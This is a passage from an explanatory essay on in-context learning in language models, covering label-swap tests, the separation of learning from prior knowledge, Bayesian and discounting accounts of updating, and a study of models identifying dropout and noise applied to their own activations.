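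Halawi and colleagues then identified five GPT-J heads that attended to the labels of demonstrations from the query's class and made those labels more likely. They call these "false induction heads", after induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current text and copy what came next. Removing the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between correct and reassigned labels.

These five heads behave much like the heads that copy whatever label the demonstrations support in a foo/bar prompt, so they may not specialise in false labels as their name suggests. Removing them reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct, but removing general-purpose label-copying heads could have the same effect, because word meaning would still favour the right answer. Removing the five heads and testing with arbitrary labels would show whether they also copy labels when none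 are false.

Halawi and colleagues made a related comparison by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Intermediate layers predicted the original labels better than chance with the real words reversed, but not with "A" and "B", so the intermediate answers apparently came from the ordinary meaning of the words. This result places the effect of word meaning in earlier layers than Gao and Gao do. However, the studies used different models, and the logit lens shows which answer can be decoded at a given layer, not which layers the final answer depends on.

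### Limits of the circuit

Gao and Gao's full analysis covers only three small base models, two classes, short texts, mostly single-token labels and at most twelve demonstrations. They found the same kinds of components in other sizes of Qwen3, up to 8 billion parameters, and in one instruction-trained model. They did not test long documents or models that reason before answering.

Several of their predictions failed. One concerned how much attention a reader pays to the labels of the query's class. If *n* of the *N* demonstrations belong to that class, each matching label has a score of *L* and each other label a score of 0, the predicted share is

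*n*e^*L* / (*n*e^*L* + *N* − *n* + *S*),

where *S* covers the rest of the prompt. With *L* = 2 and *S* = 20, the share would rise from 0.63 for six matches out of twelve to 0.70 for nine out of eighteen. The formula fitted prompts with twelve demonstrations well, but with eighteen it predicted too much attention for over 90% of heads. One reader gave the matching labels 0.18 of its attention when there were six of them and 0.19 when there were nine. We therefore can't use the twelve-demonstration results to predict how strongly these heads would respond to a much longer prompt.

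Fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations made the reader heads about three times as important. It left the heads that suppress recent labels unchanged, although the researchers had expected it to strengthen them.

Gao and Gao describe the circuit as complete within the layers where it operates, but it does not reproduce the model exactly. On one set of prompts with symbol labels, Qwen3-4B had a margin of 0.55 nats, while the circuit's 189 heads alone produced about 1.4. The circuit's margin is larger because it leaves out heads that oppose the answer.

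The result also depends heavily on what replaces the outputs of the other heads. The researchers first took replacements from the next prompt in their dataset. For natural-word labels, that prompt often contained the same texts with the labels swapped, so the replacement introduced the opposite mapping. For symbol labels, it contained the same texts and the same mapping under other label words. This made an earlier, 79-head version of the circuit look better than it was. When the replacements came from different texts with the same pair of labels, its margin fell from 0.49 nats above the full model's to 0.28 nats below it. A swap test that uses this method therefore needs replacement prompts with a matching label assignment.

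Copying from label tokens also can't explain every correct answer. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) points out that a model that only copied labels would fail when the correct label never appears in the demonstrations. This case doesn't arise in a balanced swap test because every label appears in the prompt.

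## What a result does and does not establish

Suppose swapping the labels in a prompt lowers the margin of "positive" over "negative" from 2 nats to 1. If the experimenter reads the probabilities directly and the two prompts differ only in their label words, the swap caused the change. This result covers only the prompt tested, and it does not show how the swap had its effect. A model that favours whichever label comes last in the prompt would also respond to the swap. To conclude that the model used the mapping from inputs to labels, the experimenter needs an effect that depends on the query's class, which *R* measures.

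Even a clearly positive *R* doesn't show that the model learned the distinction the experimenter had in mind. The model may have used another difference between the classes, such as the length or subject of the reviews. If the favourable demonstrations and queries all discuss the acting and the unfavourable ones all discuss the plot, a model could match them by subject alone. Reviews that complain about the acting or praise the plot would help show whether it was using subject or sentiment.

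### What an unchanged answer leaves open

Min and colleagues distinguish two senses of learning from a prompt. In the strict sense, learning means picking up how inputs correspond to labels. In the broader sense, adapting to the kind of text, the possible labels and the format also counts as learning if it makes the model's predictions more accurate. A model can learn a good deal in the broader sense and still give the same answers after a label swap. Comparing both prompts with one that has no demonstrations would show this broader learning.

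The demonstrations may also support an answer the model would have given anyway, so that they change its probability but not the answer. Two prompts can also produce identical probabilities but lead to different answers after the same examples are added to both. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with coin tosses. An observer who starts with no view about a coin predicts heads with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* heads in *n* tosses. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both give 0.5. After four more heads, the first prediction rises to 0.75 and the second only to 0.54.

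Li and colleagues define a prediction's weight as the number of new observations it counts for. They measured it in nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters by adding the same new tosses to different prompts. For an ideal observer, a prediction based on a record of 64 tosses has a weight of 64. In the models, the weight was 20 to 53 when the prompt contained the record and 9 to 151 when it contained a summary of the same counts. The largest models did no better. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the weight was 58 to 67 for both kinds of prompt.

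An experimenter can use this method in a swap test. If a model gives similar answers after natural and swapped demonstrations, the experimenter can add the same few demonstrations to the end of both prompts and compare how much the answers to each prompt change.

The result also depends on the form of the question. When Llama-3.1-8B predicted the next toss, its probability of heads followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74 (1 would mean following it exactly), but followed a stated rate with a slope of only 0.01. When asked for the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses, the three smallest models hardly followed the record (slopes of 0.02 to 0.32) and mostly followed statements much better. A model might therefore continue a reversed pattern correctly but fail to describe it, or the other way round.

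### A learner that seems to ignore its demonstrations

Keeping the ordinary labels can be the right response to a few reversed ones. Imagine a learner that considers two rules, the ordinary one and its reverse, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its training puts the ordinary rule 10 nats ahead, or about 22,000:1. It also expects 20% of labels to be wrong under either rule. A reversed demonstration then has a probability of 0.8 under the reversed rule and 0.2 under the ordinary one, so each adds

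ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats

in favour of the reversed rule. Seven demonstrations add 9.70 nats, which isn't enough, and eight add 11.09, which is.

| Reversed demonstrations | Lead of the reversed rule (nats) | Probability of the reversed rule | Probability of the reversed label on the next item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.00 | 0.00005 | 20.0% |
| 4 | −4.45 | 0.011 | 20.7% |
| 7 | −0.30 | 0.43 | 45.6% |
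| 8 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 64.9% |
| 12 | 6.64 | 0.999 | 79.9% |

The last column accounts for the learner's assumed label error rate of 20%. After four demonstrations, the learner has moved more than halfway towards the reversed rule in nats, but the probability of the reversed label has risen by less than one percentage point, and the margin has shifted by only 0.04 nats. Someone who stopped there would probably conclude that the learner ignores its demonstrations, even after measuring probabilities, but four more demonstrations would show that it doesn't.

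The number of reversed demonstrations a learner needs depends heavily on how reliable it expects labels to be. Three are enough if it expects 1% of labels to be wrong, but it needs 50 if it expects 45% to be wrong. A learner may therefore be learning perfectly well even if its answer doesn't change after a handful of demonstrations.

After a dozen reversed demonstrations, this learner is as certain of the reversed label as it would be of the ordinary one after natural demonstrations. If models behaved the same way, *P* should have shrunk almost to zero. But Kossen and colleagues found that their models remained less certain with reversed labels even when demonstrations filled the prompt. The simple Bayesian argument can therefore explain why a short test fails, but not a lasting gap.

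### Evidence that models update differently

A learner that treats its observations as interchangeable makes the same predictions whatever their order. The large order effects that Lu and colleagues found in film reviews contradict the idea that the models they tested learn this way. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a less obvious consequence of interchangeability, the martingale property. It requires a learner's predictions to stay the same on average when the learner generates more observations itself and adds them to the data.

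Take an observer who has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses and predicts heads with probability 31/52. If this observer imagines the next toss, the prediction afterwards becomes 32/53 for an imagined head and 31/53 for an imagined tail. Weighted by their probabilities, these average

(31/52)(32/53) + (21/52)(31/53) = 31/52,

so imagining data has taught the observer nothing. A model whose average prediction drifts has acquired a new view from data that it made up.

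Falck and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-4, though they ran only some of the tests on GPT-4. After 50 coin-like observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. With normally distributed numbers, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a test with made-up patient records. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

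That is good evidence against the simple learner above, at least for these older models and artificial datasets, but weaker evidence against Bayesian accounts in general. A Bayesian learner that expects the rule to change partway through would give recent observations more weight, so it would fail a test based on the assumption that order is irrelevant.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025). All the models they tested started with a preference for heads, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining errors to such poor starting points rather than to faulty updating. However, Bayesian updating fit the models well only after the researchers gave older tosses less weight. In their formula, each new toss multiplies the weight of everything before it by a fixed factor. The best-fitting factor was 0.88 for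 Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-trained version. A toss ten places back would keep 28% of its weight in the first model and less than 0.1% in the second.

The test sequence switched from a coin with 75% heads to one with 25% heads after 50 tosses, so some discounting of earlier tosses was sensible. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that instruction training generally lowers the discount factor, but in one of the three pairs of models they report, Mistral-7B, it rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

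Discounting could explain a lasting gap. Suppose it also applied to reversed labels, while the preference from training kept its full 10 nats. If each demonstration were worth 1.39 nats before discounting, their total evidence could never exceed 1.39 / (1 − factor). With a factor of 0.88, that limit is 11.6 nats. The learner would need 16 demonstrations instead of eight to switch to the reversed rule, which would never lead by more than 1.6 nats. With a factor of 0.47, the limit is 2.6 nats and the learner would never switch.

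Bigelow and colleagues propose a different curve, in which each further demonstration adds less evidence but the total grows without limit. After *N* demonstrations, the evidence is γ*N*^(1 − α), where γ is the evidence from the first demonstration and α sets how quickly later contributions shrink. If the first adds 1.39 nats, outweighing a 10-nat preference takes 17 demonstrations when α is 0.3 and 53 when α is 0.5.

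The researchers tested this account on financial news with permuted sentiment labels, using up to 128 demonstrations. Its predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.96, and the model needed substantially more demonstrations for this task than to adopt a persona. But the researchers also varied how strongly they altered the model's internal activations, and some of the correlation must come from that. They also fitted averages over many prompts, which can look smoother than results from any single prompt. The high correlation doesn't show that a curve with no ceiling fits better than one with a ceiling.

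Running the swap test at several prompt lengths could help decide. If the swapped margin levels off well before the prompt is full, a ceiling is more likely. If it keeps rising slowly, that fits Bigelow and colleagues' curve. The experimenter should average over several orders of the examples at each length because, according to earlier work cited in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models are Bayesian only on average over orderings.

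It is unclear whether larger models come closer to the ideal. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models assign statements probabilities that are more consistent with Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues found no such improvement for coin tosses, and neither did Gupta and colleagues in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

### What the prior part contains

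Several things can produce *P*, so it is not a measure of memorised data. The model may associate favourable reviews with the word "positive", as Min and colleagues suggest, or the prompt may contain an instruction to classify sentiment. The model also needs a general ability to tell praise from complaint. Even a review written after the model was trained would give a positive *P*.

Testing whether a model has memorised a test set requires a comparison in which memorisation is the main difference. If the training data are public, an experimenter can search them for the test items and compare *P* for items that appear there with *P* for similar items that don't. If the data aren't public, the experimenter can compare *P* for the test items with *P* for texts written after training ended, provided that the two groups are equally easy to classify.

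Arbitrary labels remove the influence of the label words, but the model may still have learned to recognise the two classes in training. To rule that out, the test must use a task that is new to the model.

Kossen and colleagues' authorship test on private messages comes closest to this. They took the last 151 messages two of them had exchanged on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and removed 42 that were links, article summaries, missed-call notices or meeting notes. That left 58 messages from one author and 51 from the other, with a median length of 68 characters. They truncated messages to 200 characters and presented them in random order. Over 500 runs, every model did better than chance except the instruction-trained Falcon-7B, and larger Llama 2 models did better than smaller ones.

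This is strong evidence that models can learn a new mapping from a prompt, but it is less clear what they learned about the two writers. When one writer sent several messages in a row, the researchers counted each as a separate item, so a query could continue a thought from one of the demonstrations. A model could then identify the writer by matching the topic. Drawing queries only from conversations that don't appear in the demonstrations would test whether the model had learned anything about style.

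All 500 runs drew on the same 109 messages from the same two people, so the results give a precise average for this pair of writers but don't show how well the models would do with another pair.

The test is also hard to repeat, because another team would have to collect its own dataset. Kossen and colleagues published only six sample messages and have not released the full dataset, partly to keep it out of future training data.

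### From conflicting prompts to ordinary ones

Most people who put examples in a prompt choose labels that match what the words mean. A swap test measures what a model does when the labels are reversed, and the model may use the examples differently in that case. It might give reversed labels less weight, treating them as errors, or more weight, because they conflict with what it learned in training.

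Splitting the margin into *R* and *P* assumes that the demonstrations contribute the same amount whether their labels are natural or reversed. Suppose they contribute 1 nat with natural labels and 3 nats with reversed ones, while word meaning contributes 3 nats in both prompts. The natural margin is then 4 nats, and the swapped margin, scored for the label that the demonstrations support, is 0. The formulas give *R* = 2 and *P* = 2. This *R* is the average of the demonstrations' two contributions but is wrong for each prompt, and *P* is 1 nat too low for both.

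Measuring a third margin might reveal this error, which the first two can't. The experimenter can give exactly half the demonstrations in each class the wrong label, so that the demonstrations favour neither rule, and score the original label in all three prompts. In the example, the original label's margin is 4 nats with natural labels and 0 with reversed ones. If the demonstrations contributed equally in both, the half-and-half prompt should give about 2. Here it would give 3, which would show that the contributions were unequal. The check isn't perfect, because contradictory labels may themselves make a model less certain.

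Kossen and colleagues found that models performed worse when the demonstrations had random labels. This suggests that natural demonstrations contribute something even where they agree with a model's preferences from training. But some random labels contradict those preferences, so the results don't completely isolate the effect of natural demonstrations.

Reliance can also differ between queries in the same prompt. If *R* is 0.8, the demonstrations make no difference to the answer for an obvious rave with a *P* of 3, but they could decide it for a lukewarm review with a *P* of 0.3 if they favoured the other label. An average over easy reviews would understate how much the demonstrations matter for difficult ones, which are usually the reason for providing demonstrations.

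In practice, prompts do sometimes conflict with what a model learned in training, for instance when developers use a prompt to override it. Kossen and colleagues add that a user's later input might easily override such a prompt in turn. The results of a swap test apply more directly to these situations than to prompts that agree with the model's training.

### A hard case: naming changes to a model's own activations

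In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations, the internal values it computes, while it processed a sentence. They used either dropout, which sets a random share of the values to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each value. They then asked the model which one they had used, information that doesn't appear in the text.

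In the part of the study with demonstrations, the researchers showed each of eight models one to nine pairs of altered sentences. Each pair had one example of dropout and one of noise, followed by their names. The query was a new altered sentence. The researchers randomised the order within each pair, the order of the names in the final question, and which name went with "A" and which with "B". A preference for the last label or for a letter should therefore average out.

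They also varied the names. Some prompts used the correct names, and others swapped them, calling dropout "noise" and noise "dropout". Others used synonyms ("masking" and "jitter") or unrelated pairs such as "X" and "Y", with each pair assigned both ways. The study therefore includes both a full swap and arbitrary labels.

Most of the eight models improved with more correctly labelled examples, and three exceeded 75% accuracy. Two of the eight, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, also learned from examples with the label names swapped, but not as well as from correct ones. When the labels were "X" and "Y", the difference between the two label assignments was much smaller in Qwen3-32B, and which assignment did better depended on which alteration was stronger.

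For these two models, the results separate learning from existing knowledge fairly well. The models can learn the inverted names only from the demonstrations, so *R* must be positive. The advantage of the correct names implies that *P* is also positive, and the "X" and "Y" results make it unlikely that an arbitrary pair of words would produce that advantage. Fornasiere and colleagues ask whether the demonstrations sharpen an understanding the models already have or teach them a new signal, but demonstrations can do both.

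The evidence is weaker for the other models. The researchers say the results for Gemma4-31B and Mistral-Small-24B are harder to interpret because unrelated labels might produce a similar pattern. Llama3.1-8B stayed near chance. The researchers conclude that all models but one learned, although in the section on inverted labels they describe Olmo3.1-32B as flat around chance too.

Tests without demonstrations provide some separate evidence about *P*, but a strong label bias nearly hides it. At the lowest strengths, Qwen3-32B answered "dropout" for 95.8% of the sentences altered by dropout and "noise" for only 4.4% of those altered by noise, for an average accuracy of about 50%. At the highest strengths, the figures were 99.0% and 14.5%, for an average of about 57%. If every answer was one of the two names, converting these shares to log-odds gives a label bias of about 3.1 nats at the low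 strengths and 3.2 at the high ones. *P* rises from about 0.02 to 1.4. These values are rough because they come from shares of answers, not from the margins on individual sentences.

*P* can hardly come from memorised examples here, because the researchers concluded from the models' technical reports that none of the models had undergone either alteration in training. But part of *P* may come from the prompt. In the published example, the final question describes dropout as "random neuron zeroing" and noise as "additive gaussian perturbation", so inverted demonstrations contradict a written definition as well as a familiar name. A model that connected its altered state with the description would do better with the correct names even if it didn't know what the names meant. Removing the descriptions from the question would test this.

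Without demonstrations, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B showed the expected pattern for the correct names and for "masking" and "jitter", but for none of the 50 pairs used as unrelated controls. Those controls included "blanking" and "fuzzing", and "suppression" and "injection", which describe the two alterations reasonably well. A model that understood how it had been altered might be expected to show the pattern for these pairs too. The models' knowledge may be tied to a few technical words, or they may have interpreted the other words differently than the researchers would.

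The models might also be telling the alterations apart by how strong they are. Fornasiere and colleagues argue against this because accuracy with one pair of examples rose to at least 60% when both alterations were strong. But they set the range of strengths for each alteration separately, so two alterations at the top of their ranges may not disturb a model equally. If the strengths varied independently from sentence to sentence within a prompt, a model could no longer reliably tell the alterations apart by which was stronger, and one that still learned their names would have to be using the kind of alteration.
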